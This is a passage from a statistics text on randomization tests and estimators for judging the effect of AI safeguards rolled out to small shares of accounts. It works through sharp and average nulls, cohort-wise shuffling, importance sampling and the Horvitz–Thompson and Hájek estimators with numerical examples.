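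An assignment's probability depends only on the number of treated units in each cohort, so assignments with the same counts are equally likely. The analyst can shuffle the arm labels within each cohort and weight every shuffle equally. *Agnostic Model-Assisted Estimation with Machine Learning for Survey Data* (2026) derives this for units that share one assignment probability, and the same cancellation works within each cohort. Shuffling within cohorts avoids the error in the earlier pooling example, where shuffling across cohorts made a useless safeguard look harmful.

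The calculation no longer uses the assignment probabilities, so the analyst does not need to know them. If a faulty configuration gave the intervention to 4% of a cohort instead of the planned 5%, the test is still valid, provided the fault affected every unit in the cohort equally.

Small cohorts limit what the test can detect because they allow few shuffles. If one cohort has four organisations with one treated, and another has three with two treated, there are only 4 × 3 = 12 possible shuffles, so the p-value cannot be below 1/12. A cohort in which nobody is treated has only one arrangement, so it contributes nothing to the test. This has about a 60% chance of happening in a cohort of 50 organisations at a 1% ramp. *Another look at the Lady Tasting Tea and differences between permutation tests and randomization tests* (2019) points out that fixing the group sizes leaves fewer arrangements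 than tossing a coin for each unit, which raises the smallest attainable p-value.

### Two ways to redraw

When the probabilities differ within a cohort, plain shuffling gives assignments the wrong probabilities. Branson and Bind offer two alternatives. One is rejection sampling, in which the computer tosses all the biased coins as before and discards every draw that does not match the real assignment on the chosen feature. The draws it keeps automatically have the right rescaled probabilities, but it can discard most of its draws. With the 100,000 accounts above, at best about one draw in 240 would match the total number treated.

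In importance sampling, the computer shuffles the observed labels so that every draw matches, then corrects for the fact that the design would not have made those shuffles equally likely. Each shuffle gets a weight v_m, equal to its probability under the product formula. The estimated p-value is the weight of the shuffles with a large enough statistic, divided by the weight of all of them:

p = ∑ v_m · 1(|t_m| ≥ |t_obs|) / ∑ v_m

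Here 1(·) equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. The division cancels any common factor in the weights, so the rescaling is unnecessary. The estimate is biased, but the bias shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/M, where M is the number of shuffles.

### Branson and Bind's simulation

Branson and Bind tried both methods on 100 simulated units, 50 in each of two groups. They drew each unit's assignment probability once from a bell-shaped distribution around 0.5, which gave values between 0.22 and 0.87. Within each group, outcomes followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the group averages differed by 0, 1.5 or 3. The treatment raised every unit's outcome by the same amount, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. For each combination of group difference and treatment effect, they randomized the units 1,000 times and ran four tests, each with 1,000 redraws.

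The first example is a single assignment with a gap of 3 and a true effect of 0.5. It assigned 30 units from the low-outcome group and 24 from the high-outcome group to treatment. That imbalance alone would lower the difference between the arms by about 0.36, offsetting most of the true effect. The table gives the one-sided p-values for this assignment and the average time each test took in the full simulation.

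| Feature that redraws must match | p-value | Seconds per 1,000 redraws |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| Total treated | 0.57 | 1.22 |
| Treated in the low-outcome group | 0.08 | 2.14 |
| Both of these counts | 0.00 | 34.75 |

Matching only the total barely helps here, because a redraw with 54 treated units can still take any mix of the two groups. Matching the number treated in each group fixes the mix and makes the effect obvious. The p-value of 0.00 is a rounded share of 1,000 redraws, and the +1 formula would give at least 0.001.

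The full simulation ranked the tests the same way as the single assignment, which is weak evidence on its own because it was chosen to show an imbalance. All four tests rejected a true null about 5% of the time, as they should in theory. When the groups had the same average outcome, the tests were equally powerful. As the gap between those averages widened, the two tests that fixed the low-outcome group's count became more powerful than the unrestricted test, but the test that fixed only the total did not.

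Importance sampling was faster, taking 0.68 seconds for 1,000 shuffles and 16.31 seconds for 25,000. With 1,000 shuffles, though, the test rejected a true null hypothesis substantially more than 5% of the time. This error rate fell toward 5% as the number of shuffles rose.

A random shuffle ignores the assignment probabilities, so it seldom resembles an assignment the design is likely to produce. For probabilities drawn from Branson and Bind's distribution, a typical real assignment is on the order of 10,000 times as probable as a typical shuffle. A few unusually probable shuffles then carry nearly all the weight, and the p-value depends on whether those few happen to have a large test statistic.

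Harrison (2010), in *Conservative Hypothesis Tests and Confidence Intervals using Importance Sampling*, proves that a small correction makes the test valid for any number of shuffles. The analyst adds the weight of the real assignment, v_obs, to both the numerator and the denominator, which is the weighted version of the +1 formula. This can greatly reduce power because the p-value can never be smaller than v_obs divided by the total weight. In Branson and Bind's setting with 1,000 shuffles, that ratio would often be above 0.05, in which case the test could not reject. The correction is still worth making because an analyst can see low power and fix it with more shuffles or a better sampling method, but may not notice that an uncorrected test is invalid.

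### Methods for large traffic

Better methods directly sample independent coin flips conditioned on their total. *SIMPLE* (2022) describes one that splits the list of units in half, draws how many of the treated units belong to each half, and repeats this within each half until every unit has an arm. Heng, Jacob and Ju (2020), in *A simple Markov chain for independent Bernoulli variables conditioned on their sum*, estimate that the number of operations needed for exact sampling is roughly the number of units times the number treated. For a million accounts at a 1% ramp, that is 10 billion operations.

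Heng and colleagues study a method based on swaps that takes less computation. Write the odds of unit i as o_i = e_i / (1 − e_i). The computer picks one treated unit j and one control unit k at random, and exchanges their arms with probability min(1, o_k / o_j). The number of treated units never changes, and after enough swaps the assignment is close to a draw from the right distribution. They prove that about N log N swaps are enough when the treated share stays constant as N grows, or about 14 million swaps for a million accounts. They leave open the case of very few treated units, which is the relevant one for early ramps, but their experiments with only 10 treated units suggest that it needs fewer swaps.

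"Close to" the right distribution is awkward for a test whose main attraction is exactness. Berrett, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *The conditional permutation test for independence while controlling for confounders*, avoid the problem by starting from the real assignment. Under the null it is already a draw from the right distribution, and swapping preserves that distribution. Their procedure has three steps:

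1. Starting from the real assignment, pair up all the units at random, decide for each pair whether to swap its arms, and repeat this for a set number of rounds. Call the result the hub.
2. Starting from the hub, run M separate sequences of the same number of rounds, which gives M redraws.
3. Compare the real statistic with those of the redraws, using the +1 formula.

The real assignment and the redraws are all the same number of rounds from the hub, so under the null they are all equally likely to have the largest statistic. The test is therefore valid even with very few rounds, but it has less power because the redraws closely resemble the real assignment. Berrett and colleagues used 50 rounds in their experiments. With a million accounts and 1,000 redraws, that would require about 25 billion decisions about pairs, but a developer could split the work among many machines. To also hold each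 cohort's treated count fixed, the computer would form pairs only within cohorts.

Berrett and colleagues also show that the result does not change if every unit's odds are wrong by the same factor. The same error can change the result of the unrestricted test. A developer who knows that one account's odds of treatment were three times another's can therefore run the restricted test without knowing the exact overall share treated.

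*Permutation tests using arbitrary permutation distributions* (Ramdas, Barber and colleagues, 2022) gives a modified p-value that corrects for a computer choosing some shuffles more often than others. It does not correct for a design that gave units different chances of treatment, because the method assumes that the units are interchangeable under the null.

### Small ramps and rare harms

The proof of validity covers a 1% ramp and a rare harm as well as Branson and Bind's 100 simulated units. Their evidence on power is harder to apply to a 1% ramp and a rare harm, because every simulated unit had at least a 22% chance of treatment and the outcomes were continuous. The conditional test also had a lot of variance to remove in their simulation, since group membership accounted for about 69% of the variance in outcomes when the gap was 3.

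Rare yes-or-no harms are much harder to predict in this sense. In the earlier service with 90,000 low-risk and 10,000 high-risk accounts, the high-risk ones were 20 times as likely to cause harm. Cohort membership still explains only about 1% of the variance, because nearly all the high-risk accounts were harmless too.

A large-sample formula shows how little there is to gain. *Semiparametric Dynamic Logit Model with Endogenous Networks* (2026) gives an approximation for independent coins whose total is fixed at its expected value. Applied to the number of harmful units treated, H, it becomes

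Var(H | total treated) ≈ ∑ q_i (y_i − ȳ)², where q_i = e_i(1 − e_i) and ȳ = ∑ q_i y_i / ∑ q_i

Without the restriction, the variance is ∑ q_i y_i². If 290 of the 100,000 accounts are harmful, ȳ is 0.0029. Fixing the total treated count then lowers the variance by 0.3%, and fixing the count in each cohort lowers it by 1.4%. For a harm this rare, shuffling within cohorts helps mainly by protecting against wrongly recorded probabilities. The gains could be closer to those in the simulation for common outcomes that vary predictably between accounts, such as, perhaps, the rate of wrongly refused requests.

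Simulating normally distributed outcomes also doesn't show the problem of having very few events. Suppose there are five harmful accounts in a 1% ramp of a new safeguard, and all five are controls. This is the best possible result for the safeguard, but it would happen with probability 0.99^5, or about 0.95, under the null, so it is no evidence that the safeguard works.

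## Theory: no effect on anyone versus no effect on average

The tests so far are valid for the sharp null of no effect on anyone, but a developer usually cares more about the average null of no effect on average. Suppose a stricter refusal policy stops some users from getting dangerous help, but an equal number reword their requests and get something worse. A small p-value would then be sound evidence that the policy affected someone, but it would mislead a developer who took it as evidence about total harm.

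Statisticians have argued about this for decades. *Randomization Inference beyond the Sharp Null* (Caughey, Dafoe and colleagues, 2021) quotes Neyman's 1935 description of the sharp null as "uninteresting and academic". *Randomization Tests for Weak Null Hypotheses in Randomized Experiments* (Wu and Ding, 2018) explains the technical difficulty with the average null. It does not determine the missing half of the table of potential outcomes, so the analyst can't work out what other assignments would have given without assuming more.

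### How the test goes wrong

*On the Validity of Fisher Randomization Tests under the Weak Null* (Sudijono, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2026) gives an example with six units. The outcome can be read as a severity score, with 0 for a harmless answer and 1 for a very harmful one.

| Account | Severity if control | Severity if treated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | ½ |
| 4 | 0 | ½ |
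| 5 | 1 | ½ |
| 6 | 1 | ½ |

The treatment makes two accounts worse and two better, and the average effect is zero. Suppose the developer treats three of the six accounts, chosen at random. If the draw picks accounts 3, 5 and 6, or accounts 4, 5 and 6, every treated account scores ½ and every control scores 0. Under the sharp null, this is the most extreme of the 20 possible arrangements, so the one-sided p-value is 1/20, or 0.05. Two of the 20 draws give this result, so a test at the 5% level rejects the null of zero average effect at least 10% of the time, even though that null is true.

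Larger experiments do not necessarily fix this. Let s₁² and s₀² be the variances of the outcomes in the treated and control arms, and n₁ and n₀ the numbers of units. When the average effect is zero, the variance of the difference between the arms' means is roughly s₁²/n₁ + s₀²/n₀. Shuffling the labels mixes the two sets of outcomes, so the variance of the reference distribution is about s₁²/n₀ + s₀²/n₁, with the denominators swapped. The two expressions are equal if the arms have the same size or the same variance, which are the two exceptions Wu and Ding identify.

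The worst case is a small ramp, where few accounts get the new safeguard. Suppose there are 1,000 treated accounts and 99,000 controls, and the variance of severity scores is four times as high under the new safeguard. The true variance of the difference in means is then nearly four times that of the reference distribution, and a 5% test rejects a true null hypothesis of zero average effect about 32% of the time.

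### Yes-or-no outcomes with one probability

When an outcome either happens or does not, its average determines its variance. So if both versions of a safeguard would produce the same overall rate of harm, outcomes vary equally in both arms. Wu and Ding note that the ordinary test then works in large samples even for the null hypothesis of no effect on average.

Sudijono and colleagues prove a stronger result for experiments in which a fair coin assigns every unit. The ordinary test is then exactly valid for the average null at any sample size, provided the analyst uses the centred Horvitz–Thompson statistic, which subtracts ½ from every outcome before weighting it. With fair coins, this statistic equals

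τ̂ = τ + (1/N) ∑ (2W_i − 1)(Y_i(1) + Y_i(0) − 1)

An account with the same outcome in both arms adds +1 or −1 to the sum, depending on the coin flip. An account that the safeguard protects or harms has an outcome of 1 in one arm and 0 in the other, so its term is always zero. The data don't show which accounts these are, so the redraws give every account a term of +1 or −1. The reference distribution is therefore at least as spread out as the true one.

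Suppose the safeguard protects two of ten accounts and harms two others. The sum then has only six terms that vary, and it reaches its maximum of 6 with probability 1/64, or 0.016. The redraws have ten varying terms and reach 6 or more with probability 56/1,024, or 0.055, which is the one-sided p-value for a sum of 6. The test is conservative here because this p-value is larger than the true probability.

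This version is a poor choice for rare harms, because subtracting ½ makes every harmless account add noise. With a million accounts, the sum has a standard deviation of about 1,000 in the redraws, so the safeguard would have to prevent roughly 2,000 harms before the test could detect the effect. Fixing the number of treated units removes that noise. Sudijono and colleagues show that testing the plain difference in averages is also exactly valid when the developer treats exactly half the units. In their simulations with rare outcomes, this test had much more power than the fair-coin version.

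These proofs rely on a symmetry that fails when all units share a treatment probability other than one half. Doubling the one-sided p-value then gives a valid test of the hypothesis that the average effect is zero or in the direction opposite to the one tested. For a two-sided test, the p-value is four times the smaller of the two one-sided p-values.

The proof compares assignments two at a time. Assignment a beats assignment b if, after a suitable relabelling of the units, a would count as at least as extreme as b in a test run on b's data. Under the null, at least one of any two assignments beats the other. Let q be the total probability of the assignments that would give a p-value of α or less. Each assignment in this group loses to assignments with a total probability of at most α. But an average member loses to assignments within the group with a total probability of at least q/2, so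 q/2 ≤ α and q ≤ 2α. Sudijono and colleagues expect a multiplier smaller than 2 to be enough for many designs.

### Unequal probabilities bring the problem back

All of these results for yes-or-no outcomes assume one treatment probability for every unit. With unequal probabilities, the ordinary test can fail badly.

Suppose a safeguard would prevent harm by five high-risk accounts and cause harm by five ordinary ones, and no other account is harmful in either arm. The average effect is zero. The developer treats high-risk accounts with probability 0.9 and ordinary ones with probability 0.1. In one run of the experiment, the analyst finds two harmful accounts, both ordinary and both treated. Under the sharp null, these two accounts would have been harmful in either arm, so the p-value is the probability that both were treated, 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

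The two-sided test with the Horvitz–Thompson statistic gives results like this too often. At the 5% level, it rejects the null hypothesis of no average effect in about 10% of runs, even though that hypothesis is true. With 100 protected and 100 harmed accounts, it does so in about 45% of runs, and the rate approaches 49% as both groups grow.

This happens because the analyst sees harm only from accounts that landed in their unlikely arm, where each has a weight of 1/0.1 = 10. When the computer redraws the arms, it keeps the list of harmful accounts fixed and usually moves them to their likely arm, where their weight is only 1/0.9, or about 1.1. The estimates from the redraws therefore vary far less than the real estimate does. Accounts that would be harmful in either arm reduce the problem, because the redraws treat them correctly.

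The centred count S works well for the sharp null, but it is also a poor measure of the average effect because it gives more weight to units whose treatment probability is near one half. Its expected value is ∑ e_i(1 − e_i)τ_i, where τ_i is the effect on unit i. For example, suppose a safeguard prevents 100 harms in a cohort with a 50% chance of treatment and causes 100 in a cohort with a 10% chance. S then averages −25 + 9 = −16, with a standard deviation of about 3.7 in the redraws. The analyst would almost always conclude that the safeguard reduces harm, although it causes as much as it prevents. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator is a better starting point for questions about the average because it gives every unit's effect the same weight.

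### Dividing by a standard error

Wu and Ding recommend dividing the estimated effect by its standard error (studentizing) and recalculating both for every redraw. The resulting test is exact for the sharp null. In large samples, it also rejects a true average null no more often than its stated level.

They also prove this for experiments with separate strata, which can have different treated shares. A stratum here corresponds to a cohort with its treated count held fixed. If cohort c contains a share ω_c of all units, the statistic is

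t = ∑ ω_c (ȳ_c1 − ȳ_c0) / √( ∑ ω_c² (s²_c1 / n_c1 + s²_c0 / n_c0) )

where ȳ, s² and n are the average outcome, the variance and the number of units in each arm of the cohort. The analyst shuffles the labels within each cohort and recalculates t. The proof needs a few large cohorts. Wu and Ding conjecture that something similar holds for many small ones.

The same idea works when every unit has its own probability. Write D_i for the unit's contribution to the Horvitz–Thompson estimate:

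Z = ∑ D_i / √( ∑ D_i² ), where D_i = W_i Y_i / e_i − (1 − W_i) Y_i / (1 − e_i)

The mean of D_i is the unit's own effect τ_i, so the mean of D_i² is the variance of D_i plus τ_i², and the denominator is, if anything, too large. In the redraws, the outcomes are fixed and D_i has a mean of zero, so the denominator is about right. In a large sample where many units contribute to the sum and none dominates it, both versions of Z follow a bell curve. Under the average null, the curve for the real Z is no wider than the curve for the reference Z.

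In the example with 100 protected and 100 harmed accounts, let A be the number of harmful accounts among the high-risk controls and B the number among the treated ordinary accounts. Then Z = (B − A)/√(A + B), which has a standard deviation of about 0.95. Comparing Z with the usual cutoff of 1.96 gives a false rejection rate of about 4%, down from 45%.

With very few harmful accounts, studentizing can make a two-sided test useless. In the run with two harmful accounts, Z is 1.41. The redraw puts both accounts in the control arm 81% of the time, which gives a Z of −1.41. The two-sided p-value is therefore 0.01 + 0.81 = 0.82. A "large sample" must include many harmful accounts, even if the experiment has millions of harmless ones.

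*Efficient Estimation for Staggered Rollout Designs* (2021) proves the same two guarantees for rollouts in which units start treatment at randomly chosen times, a design close to a staged release. *Randomization Inference* (2024), a survey, reports a similar result for a studentized test that keeps its exact guarantee under the sharp null.

### Testing one cohort at a time

Every unit within a cohort has the same assignment probability, so the exact results of Sudijono and colleagues apply. The analyst holds the cohort's treated count fixed, compares the two arms' harm rates and doubles the one-sided p-value. For yes-or-no outcomes this is Fisher's exact test, which standard statistical software includes. The test remains valid for the null hypothesis of no average effect in the cohort, even when the intervention is rolled out to only 1% of units or only a handful of accounts are harmful,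 although its power may be very low.

Rejecting the null of zero average effect in one cohort does not refute it for the whole service. Suppose a safeguard prevents 100 harms among 10,000 high-risk accounts and causes 100 among 90,000 ordinary ones. It lowers the harm rate by 1 percentage point in the first cohort and raises it by 0.11 points in the second. An analyst could correctly reject the null in both cohorts even though the average effect across the service is zero. *Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs* (2026) gives a related warning about tests that use only a selected part of the sample, because the average effect in that part may differ from zero even if it is zero in the full population.

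Cohort results can still support an exact claim about the overall average if every cohort's test finds an effect in the same direction. If the safeguard does not reduce average harm overall, there is at least one cohort in which it does not reduce average harm. A valid test in that cohort has at most a 5% chance of wrongly finding a reduction, so the chance of finding a reduction in every cohort is also at most 5%. The largest cohort p-value is a valid p-value for the overall claim, with no further correction.

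For example, suppose an ordinary cohort has 10,000 accounts, 1,000 of them treated, and all 60 harmful accounts are controls. The one-sided p-value is about 0.002, or 0.004 after doubling. A high-risk cohort has 1,000 accounts, 800 of them treated, and 11 of its 20 harmful accounts are treated when 16 would be expected. Its p-value is about 0.01, or 0.02 after doubling. The overall p-value is the larger of the two doubled values, 0.02. With this method, a single small cohort with too little data can prevent the conclusion, however strong the evidence from the other cohorts.

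### Trying every table that fits the data

Another exact approach, due to Chiba and to Rigdon and Hudgens, fills in the missing outcomes in every way that makes the average effect zero. The analyst tests each completed table as a sharp hypothesis. The largest p-value is valid for the average null because, if that null holds, one of the tables is the true one.

With n units and yes-or-no outcomes, there are 2ⁿ ways to fill in the outcomes that were not observed. If every unit has the same probability of treatment, all that matters is how many units would have a harmful outcome in both arms, only under treatment, only under control, or in neither arm. This reduces the number of tests needed for a complete confidence interval to one that grows like n⁴. *Exact confidence intervals for the average causal effect on a binary outcome* (Li and Ding, 2015) reduced that growth to n² for experiments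 with a fixed number of treated units. In one of its examples, with 20 units split equally between the arms, the number of tests fell from 1,225 to 308 and the interval stayed the same.

Zhang (2026), in *Fast Algorithms for Exact Confidence Intervals in Randomized Experiments with Binary Outcomes*, presents a much faster method for experiments that assign each unit by a fair coin. It needs at most 8 log₂ n tests, or about 160 for a million accounts. If all units share some other probability, Zhang's method still needs on the order of n² tests, or about a trillion for a million accounts. Zhang does not cover probabilities that differ between units. For experiments with separate unbalanced strata, the number of tests that Zhang reports grows with the product of the cubed stratum sizes, so two cohorts of 1,000 accounts each could require about 10¹⁸ tests.

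The search remains valid with unequal probabilities, but the computation it requires is only one of its problems. In the run with two harmful accounts, it would have to include a table in which the safeguard harms 100 ordinary accounts and protects 100 high-risk ones. If the cohorts are large, that table fits the data, because the other 98 harmed accounts could all be controls and all 100 protected ones could be treated. Estimates at least as far from zero as the observed one are common under that table, so the search's p-value is at least 0.72. Even with fair coins, the search has no more power than the ordinary test with the centred statistic, because it must include the table with no effects and so its p-value can never be smaller.

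For unequal probabilities, *Randomization Inference with Concentration Inequalities* (Freidling, 2026) avoids the search by deriving confidence intervals for the average effect. The intervals hold at any sample size and for any assignment probabilities, as long as units are assigned independently and outcomes lie within known limits. The analyst rejects the average null if the interval excludes zero. In large samples, the estimate must be at least about 2.7 standard errors from zero, compared with the usual 1.96, and in small samples it must be even further away.

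### Whether anyone ended up worse off

A developer may also want to know whether a safeguard harmed anyone. Caughey and colleagues show that a one-sided randomization test can address this question by testing what they call a bounded null, the hypothesis that no unit's effect exceeds some limit. If the outcome is harm and the limit is zero, the bounded null is that the safeguard made no account more harmful. Under this null, the safeguard may have helped some accounts a great deal and others not at all.

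The result holds for any known assignment design, including one with a different probability for every unit. It requires a statistic that increases with the outcomes of treated units and does not increase with those of controls. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator and the number of harmful units in the treated arm both qualify. The analyst runs the usual one-sided test of the sharp null, looking for unusually high harm among the treated. Caughey and colleagues prove that, if the bounded null is true, the resulting p-value is at least as large as the one the analyst would get by knowing every unit's control outcome. That second p-value is valid, so the first is too.

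So in the run with two harmful accounts, the one-sided p-value of 0.01 is good evidence that the safeguard made at least one account harmful, which it did. The mistake was to treat the result as evidence about the average effect. Similarly, in the earlier example with five harmful accounts, all controls, the one-sided p-value of 0.020 is evidence that the safeguard prevented harm by at least one account, even if it caused harm elsewhere.

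Since models answer partly at random, a developer may prefer to define "worse off" as having a higher probability of causing harm. The test is also valid under this definition if the accounts' outcomes are independent of one another. If treatment raises no account's probability of harm, the observed data have the same distribution as they would if each account's treated and untreated outcomes were drawn jointly so that the treated outcome was never worse.

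Failing to reject the bounded null is weak reassurance. When a safeguard is rolled out to 1% of accounts, about 99% of the accounts it would harm are controls, so their outcomes don't show the harm.

For outcomes measured on a scale, Caughey and colleagues extend the method to estimate how many units had an effect above a given size. They reanalysed a study of benzene exposure and chromosome damage, using 20 exposed people matched with 20 unexposed ones and treating exposure as if it had been randomly assigned. With 90% confidence, exposure would increase damage in at least 15 of the 40 people, and by at least 5 points in at least 9 of them. A developer could apply the same method to severity scores, but the rank-based statistics that Caughey and colleagues often found most informative have a convenient reference distribution only when units are interchangeable, so they are most naturally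 used within a single cohort.

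## Theory: estimates, intervals and the traffic a rare harm requires

A developer deciding whether to extend a safeguard to more users needs to know how large its effect was. Randomization tests can help because an analyst can use them to test any hypothesis that fills in the missing potential outcomes, including one that specifies the size of the effect.

### Testing every possible effect

Suppose the intervention shifts every unit's outcome by the same amount τ, so that Y_i(1) = Y_i(0) + τ. To test one value of τ, the analyst subtracts it from the outcomes of the treated units. If that value is correct, the adjusted outcomes don't depend on which arm a unit was assigned to, so the analyst can apply the usual test of the sharp null to them. Repeating this for many values of τ and keeping those with a p-value above 0.05 gives a 95% confidence interval, a method called inverting the test.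 The interval leaves out the true τ only when the test wrongly rejects it, which happens at most 5% of the time.

Branson and Bind did this for their ten simulated units, trying every τ from −3 to 3 in steps of 0.1. The interval was (−0.1, 2.4), which contains the true effect of 0.5. It also contains zero, because the test of no effect gave a p-value of 0.12. Using only assignments that treated six units, as the actual assignment did, gave the same interval.

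For a single best estimate, Branson and Bind take the τ with the highest p-value. This can give a misleading estimate when units have unequal assignment probabilities. If the statistic is the plain difference between the arms' averages, the p-value reaches 1 when τ equals that difference, because subtracting it makes the two averages equal. The estimate is then the raw difference whatever the assignment probabilities were (1.06 in the ten-unit example). In the earlier service with 100,000 accounts, this raw difference made a useless safeguard look harmful.

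The older Hodges–Lehmann method avoids the problem by choosing the τ for which the adjusted statistic equals its average over the redraws. For example, the statistic ∑ (W_i − e_i)Y_i averages zero over redraws when the outcomes are fixed, so the estimate is the τ that makes its adjusted value zero. For the ten units, this is 1.23.

### Why a constant shift fails for yes-or-no harms

A constant shift makes sense for a severity score, but not for a binary outcome. If τ were −0.01, an account that caused harm as a control would have an outcome of 0.99 when treated, which is impossible. The only possible nonzero shifts are 1 and −1, and a shift of −1 would require every account to be harmful without the safeguard and harmless with it. Wilson (2026), in *Randomization Inference for Matched Pairs with Binary Outcomes*, therefore calls the constant-effect hypothesis implausible for such outcomes.

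One alternative is to count the harms that the safeguard prevented among the treated accounts, minus any it caused there. The statistician Paul Rosenbaum called this kind of quantity an attributable effect. Suppose each account has a 50% chance of treatment, and the developer finds 20 harmful treated accounts and 40 harmful controls. Let k be the unknown number of treated accounts that would have been harmful as controls. Then k + 40 accounts would have been harmful as controls, and a fair coin assigned each of them to an arm. A two-sided test at the 5% level rejects k = 23, because the probability of at most 23 heads in 63 tosses is about 0.022, which is below 0.025. The test does not reject values from 24 to 60. Subtracting the 20 harms observed among treated accounts gives a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 40 for the net number of harms prevented there.

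This calculation allows the safeguard to harm some accounts while protecting others. It is simple because every account has the same assignment probability, so only the number k matters. If the probabilities differ, the analyst must also consider which accounts make up the k, and can reject a value of k only after rejecting every way it could be true.

Wilson solves a related problem for matched pairs, in which a coin toss decides which unit in each pair gets the treatment. In an example with 1,000 pairs, an event happens only to the treated unit in 70 pairs, only to the control in 30, to both in 100 and to neither in 800. The usual test of the sharp null gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.00004. Wilson's method considers every pattern of effects in which the treatment caused no more events than it prevented among the treated units, and finds the one that is hardest to reject. The p-value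 for that pattern is about 0.012, which is still good evidence but much weaker than the usual test gives.

Another alternative is to suppose that the safeguard multiplies each account's probability of causing harm by the same factor r. This suits models that answer partly at random, and it works when assignment probabilities differ. If accounts' outcomes are independent of one another, the probability that harmful account i was treated is

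r·e_i / (1 − e_i + r·e_i)

The account's own risk cancels out, so the analyst does not need to know it. For each r, the number of harmful treated accounts has the same kind of distribution as before, with these new coin biases. In the earlier example, the five harmful accounts had assignment probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9, and all five were controls. A one-sided test at the 5% level rejects every r above about 0.62. With 95% confidence, the safeguard reduced the risk by at least about 38%, if the reduction was the same for every account.

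Analysts who want the average effect without assuming a common multiplier can invert the exact tests of the average null described earlier. As Zhang notes, the data limit the possible average effects even before any test. In a service with a million accounts, 1% of them treated and almost no harm observed, the possible effects run from about −1 to +99 percentage points. The lower limit is reached if the safeguard prevented harm by every treated account, and the upper limit if it would make every control account harmful. An early ramp therefore tightly limits the total benefit so far, but barely limits the harm the safeguard might cause in accounts that have not received it.

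### Three estimators of the average effect

The full formula for the Horvitz–Thompson estimator is

τ̂ = (1/N) ∑ [W_i Y_i / e_i − (1 − W_i) Y_i / (1 − e_i)]

The estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over all possible assignments is the true average effect. For each unit i, the first term is Y_i(1)/e_i with probability e_i and zero otherwise, so its average is Y_i(1). The second term's average is Y_i(0) for the same reason. The difference between these averages is the effect on unit i, and the mean of these effects over all units is τ.

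Freidling defines a wider family of estimators that subtract a constant m from every outcome before weighting. They are all unbiased, because the weights on m cancel on average. Setting m to 0 gives the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, and setting it halfway between the lowest and highest possible outcomes gives the midpoint-centred estimator. When units are assigned independently, the variance of every member of the family is

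Var(τ̂_m) = (1/N²) ∑ [(1 − e_i)Y_i(1) + e_i Y_i(0) − m]² / (e_i(1 − e_i))

The Hájek estimator, named after the Czech statistician Jaroslav Hájek, divides each arm's weighted total by the sum of the weights in that arm:

τ̂_Hájek = ∑ (W_i Y_i / e_i) / ∑ (W_i / e_i) − ∑ ((1 − W_i)Y_i / (1 − e_i)) / ∑ ((1 − W_i) / (1 − e_i))

It is slightly biased, because the denominators are random, but often has a smaller variance. Adding a constant to every outcome also leaves the estimate unchanged. The ten-unit example, in which the true effect is 0.5, shows how much this can matter.

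| Estimator | Estimate | Estimate after adding 10 to every outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Plain difference between averages | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| Horvitz–Thompson | 1.69 | 6.45 |
| Hájek | 1.28 | 1.28 |

By chance, the treated units' weights add up to 14.5 and the controls' to 9.8, although each sum has an expected value of 10. Whenever outcomes are far from zero, part of this imbalance appears in the Horvitz–Thompson estimate as if it were an effect.

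The same thing can happen with yes-or-no outcomes. Suppose a developer treats each of a million accounts with probability 1% and records whether each user finished a legitimate task, which 90% do. Random variation in the number of treated accounts is enough to give the Horvitz–Thompson estimate a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points. Using the Hájek estimator removes nearly all of this error, and so does recording failures instead of successes. For harms that occur in one account in 10,000, the two estimators are practically identical.

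### How small probabilities inflate the variance

For yes-or-no harms and m = 0, each account adds one of four amounts to the sum in the variance formula:

| The account would be harmful | Amount added | If e_i = 0.5 | If e_i = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| in both arms | 1/(e_i(1 − e_i)) | 4 | 101 |
| only if treated | (1 − e_i)/e_i | 1 | 99 |
| only as a control | e_i/(1 − e_i) | 1 | 0.01 |
| in neither arm | 0 | 0 | 0 |

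An account that would be harmful whichever arm it was in adds about 25 times as much variance at a 1% ramp as at 50%. At 1%, most such accounts are not assigned to treatment and add nothing to the treated arm's estimate, but each one that is assigned counts as 100 accounts. At an assignment probability of 0.001, one harmful treated account in a service of 100,000 would raise the estimated harm rate by one percentage point.

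We cannot calculate the variance exactly from the data, because it depends on both potential outcomes for each account. We can instead use the same cautious substitute as in the studentized test, which is the sum of the squared contributions to the estimate, divided by N².

### Why the midpoint is a bad centre for rare harms

Aronow and Lopatto (2026), in *Minimax unbiased estimation for finite populations with bounded outcomes*, consider the simpler problem of estimating a total from a random sample. They prove that the midpoint-centred estimator has the smallest worst-case squared error of any unbiased estimator when units enter the sample independently, even with unequal probabilities. Hull (2026), in *Optimal Experimental Design and Estimation when Potential Outcomes are Bounded*, proves a similar result for experiments. Assigning every unit by a fair coin and centring at the midpoint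 minimises the worst-case error within a broad class of estimators.

These guarantees cover the outcomes that make the estimate worst, and rare harms are very far from that case. As with the fair-coin test described earlier, subtracting ½ makes every harmless account add noise. In Aronow and Lopatto's formula, each unit adds to the squared error in proportion to (y_i − ½)² for yes-or-no outcomes. This equals ¼ whether y_i is 0 or 1, so the squared error is always as large as in the worst case.

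Suppose 100 of a million accounts are harmful and the safeguard has no effect. If each account has a 50% chance of treatment, the midpoint-centred estimate has a standard error of 0.1 percentage points, ten times the harm rate of 0.01%. The Horvitz–Thompson estimate has a standard error of 0.002 points. If the chance of treatment is 1%, the standard errors are 0.5 and 0.01 points respectively. In both cases, centring at the midpoint makes the standard error 50 times as large.

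The analyst may choose any centre before seeing the outcomes, including a different one for each account based on its predicted risk. For a harm this rare, the best constant centre is close to zero and gives almost no improvement over the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. Good predictions could help more with common outcomes such as wrongful refusals.

### Which accounts the average describes

All three estimators target the average effect over all units in the experiment, weighted equally. Analysts can get a more precise estimate by giving less weight to units with extreme assignment probabilities, or by dropping them, but they are then estimating a different average effect.

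Consider a service with 90,000 ordinary accounts and 10,000 high-risk ones. A new safeguard raises the harm rate among ordinary accounts from 0.10% to 0.25%, and lowers it among high-risk accounts from 2% to 1%. It would cause 135 harms and prevent 100, so it makes the service slightly worse. The developer treats ordinary accounts with probability 0.01 and high-risk accounts with probability 0.5. Three ways of averaging the true effects give very different answers:

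| Weighting | Average effect on the harm rate, in percentage points |
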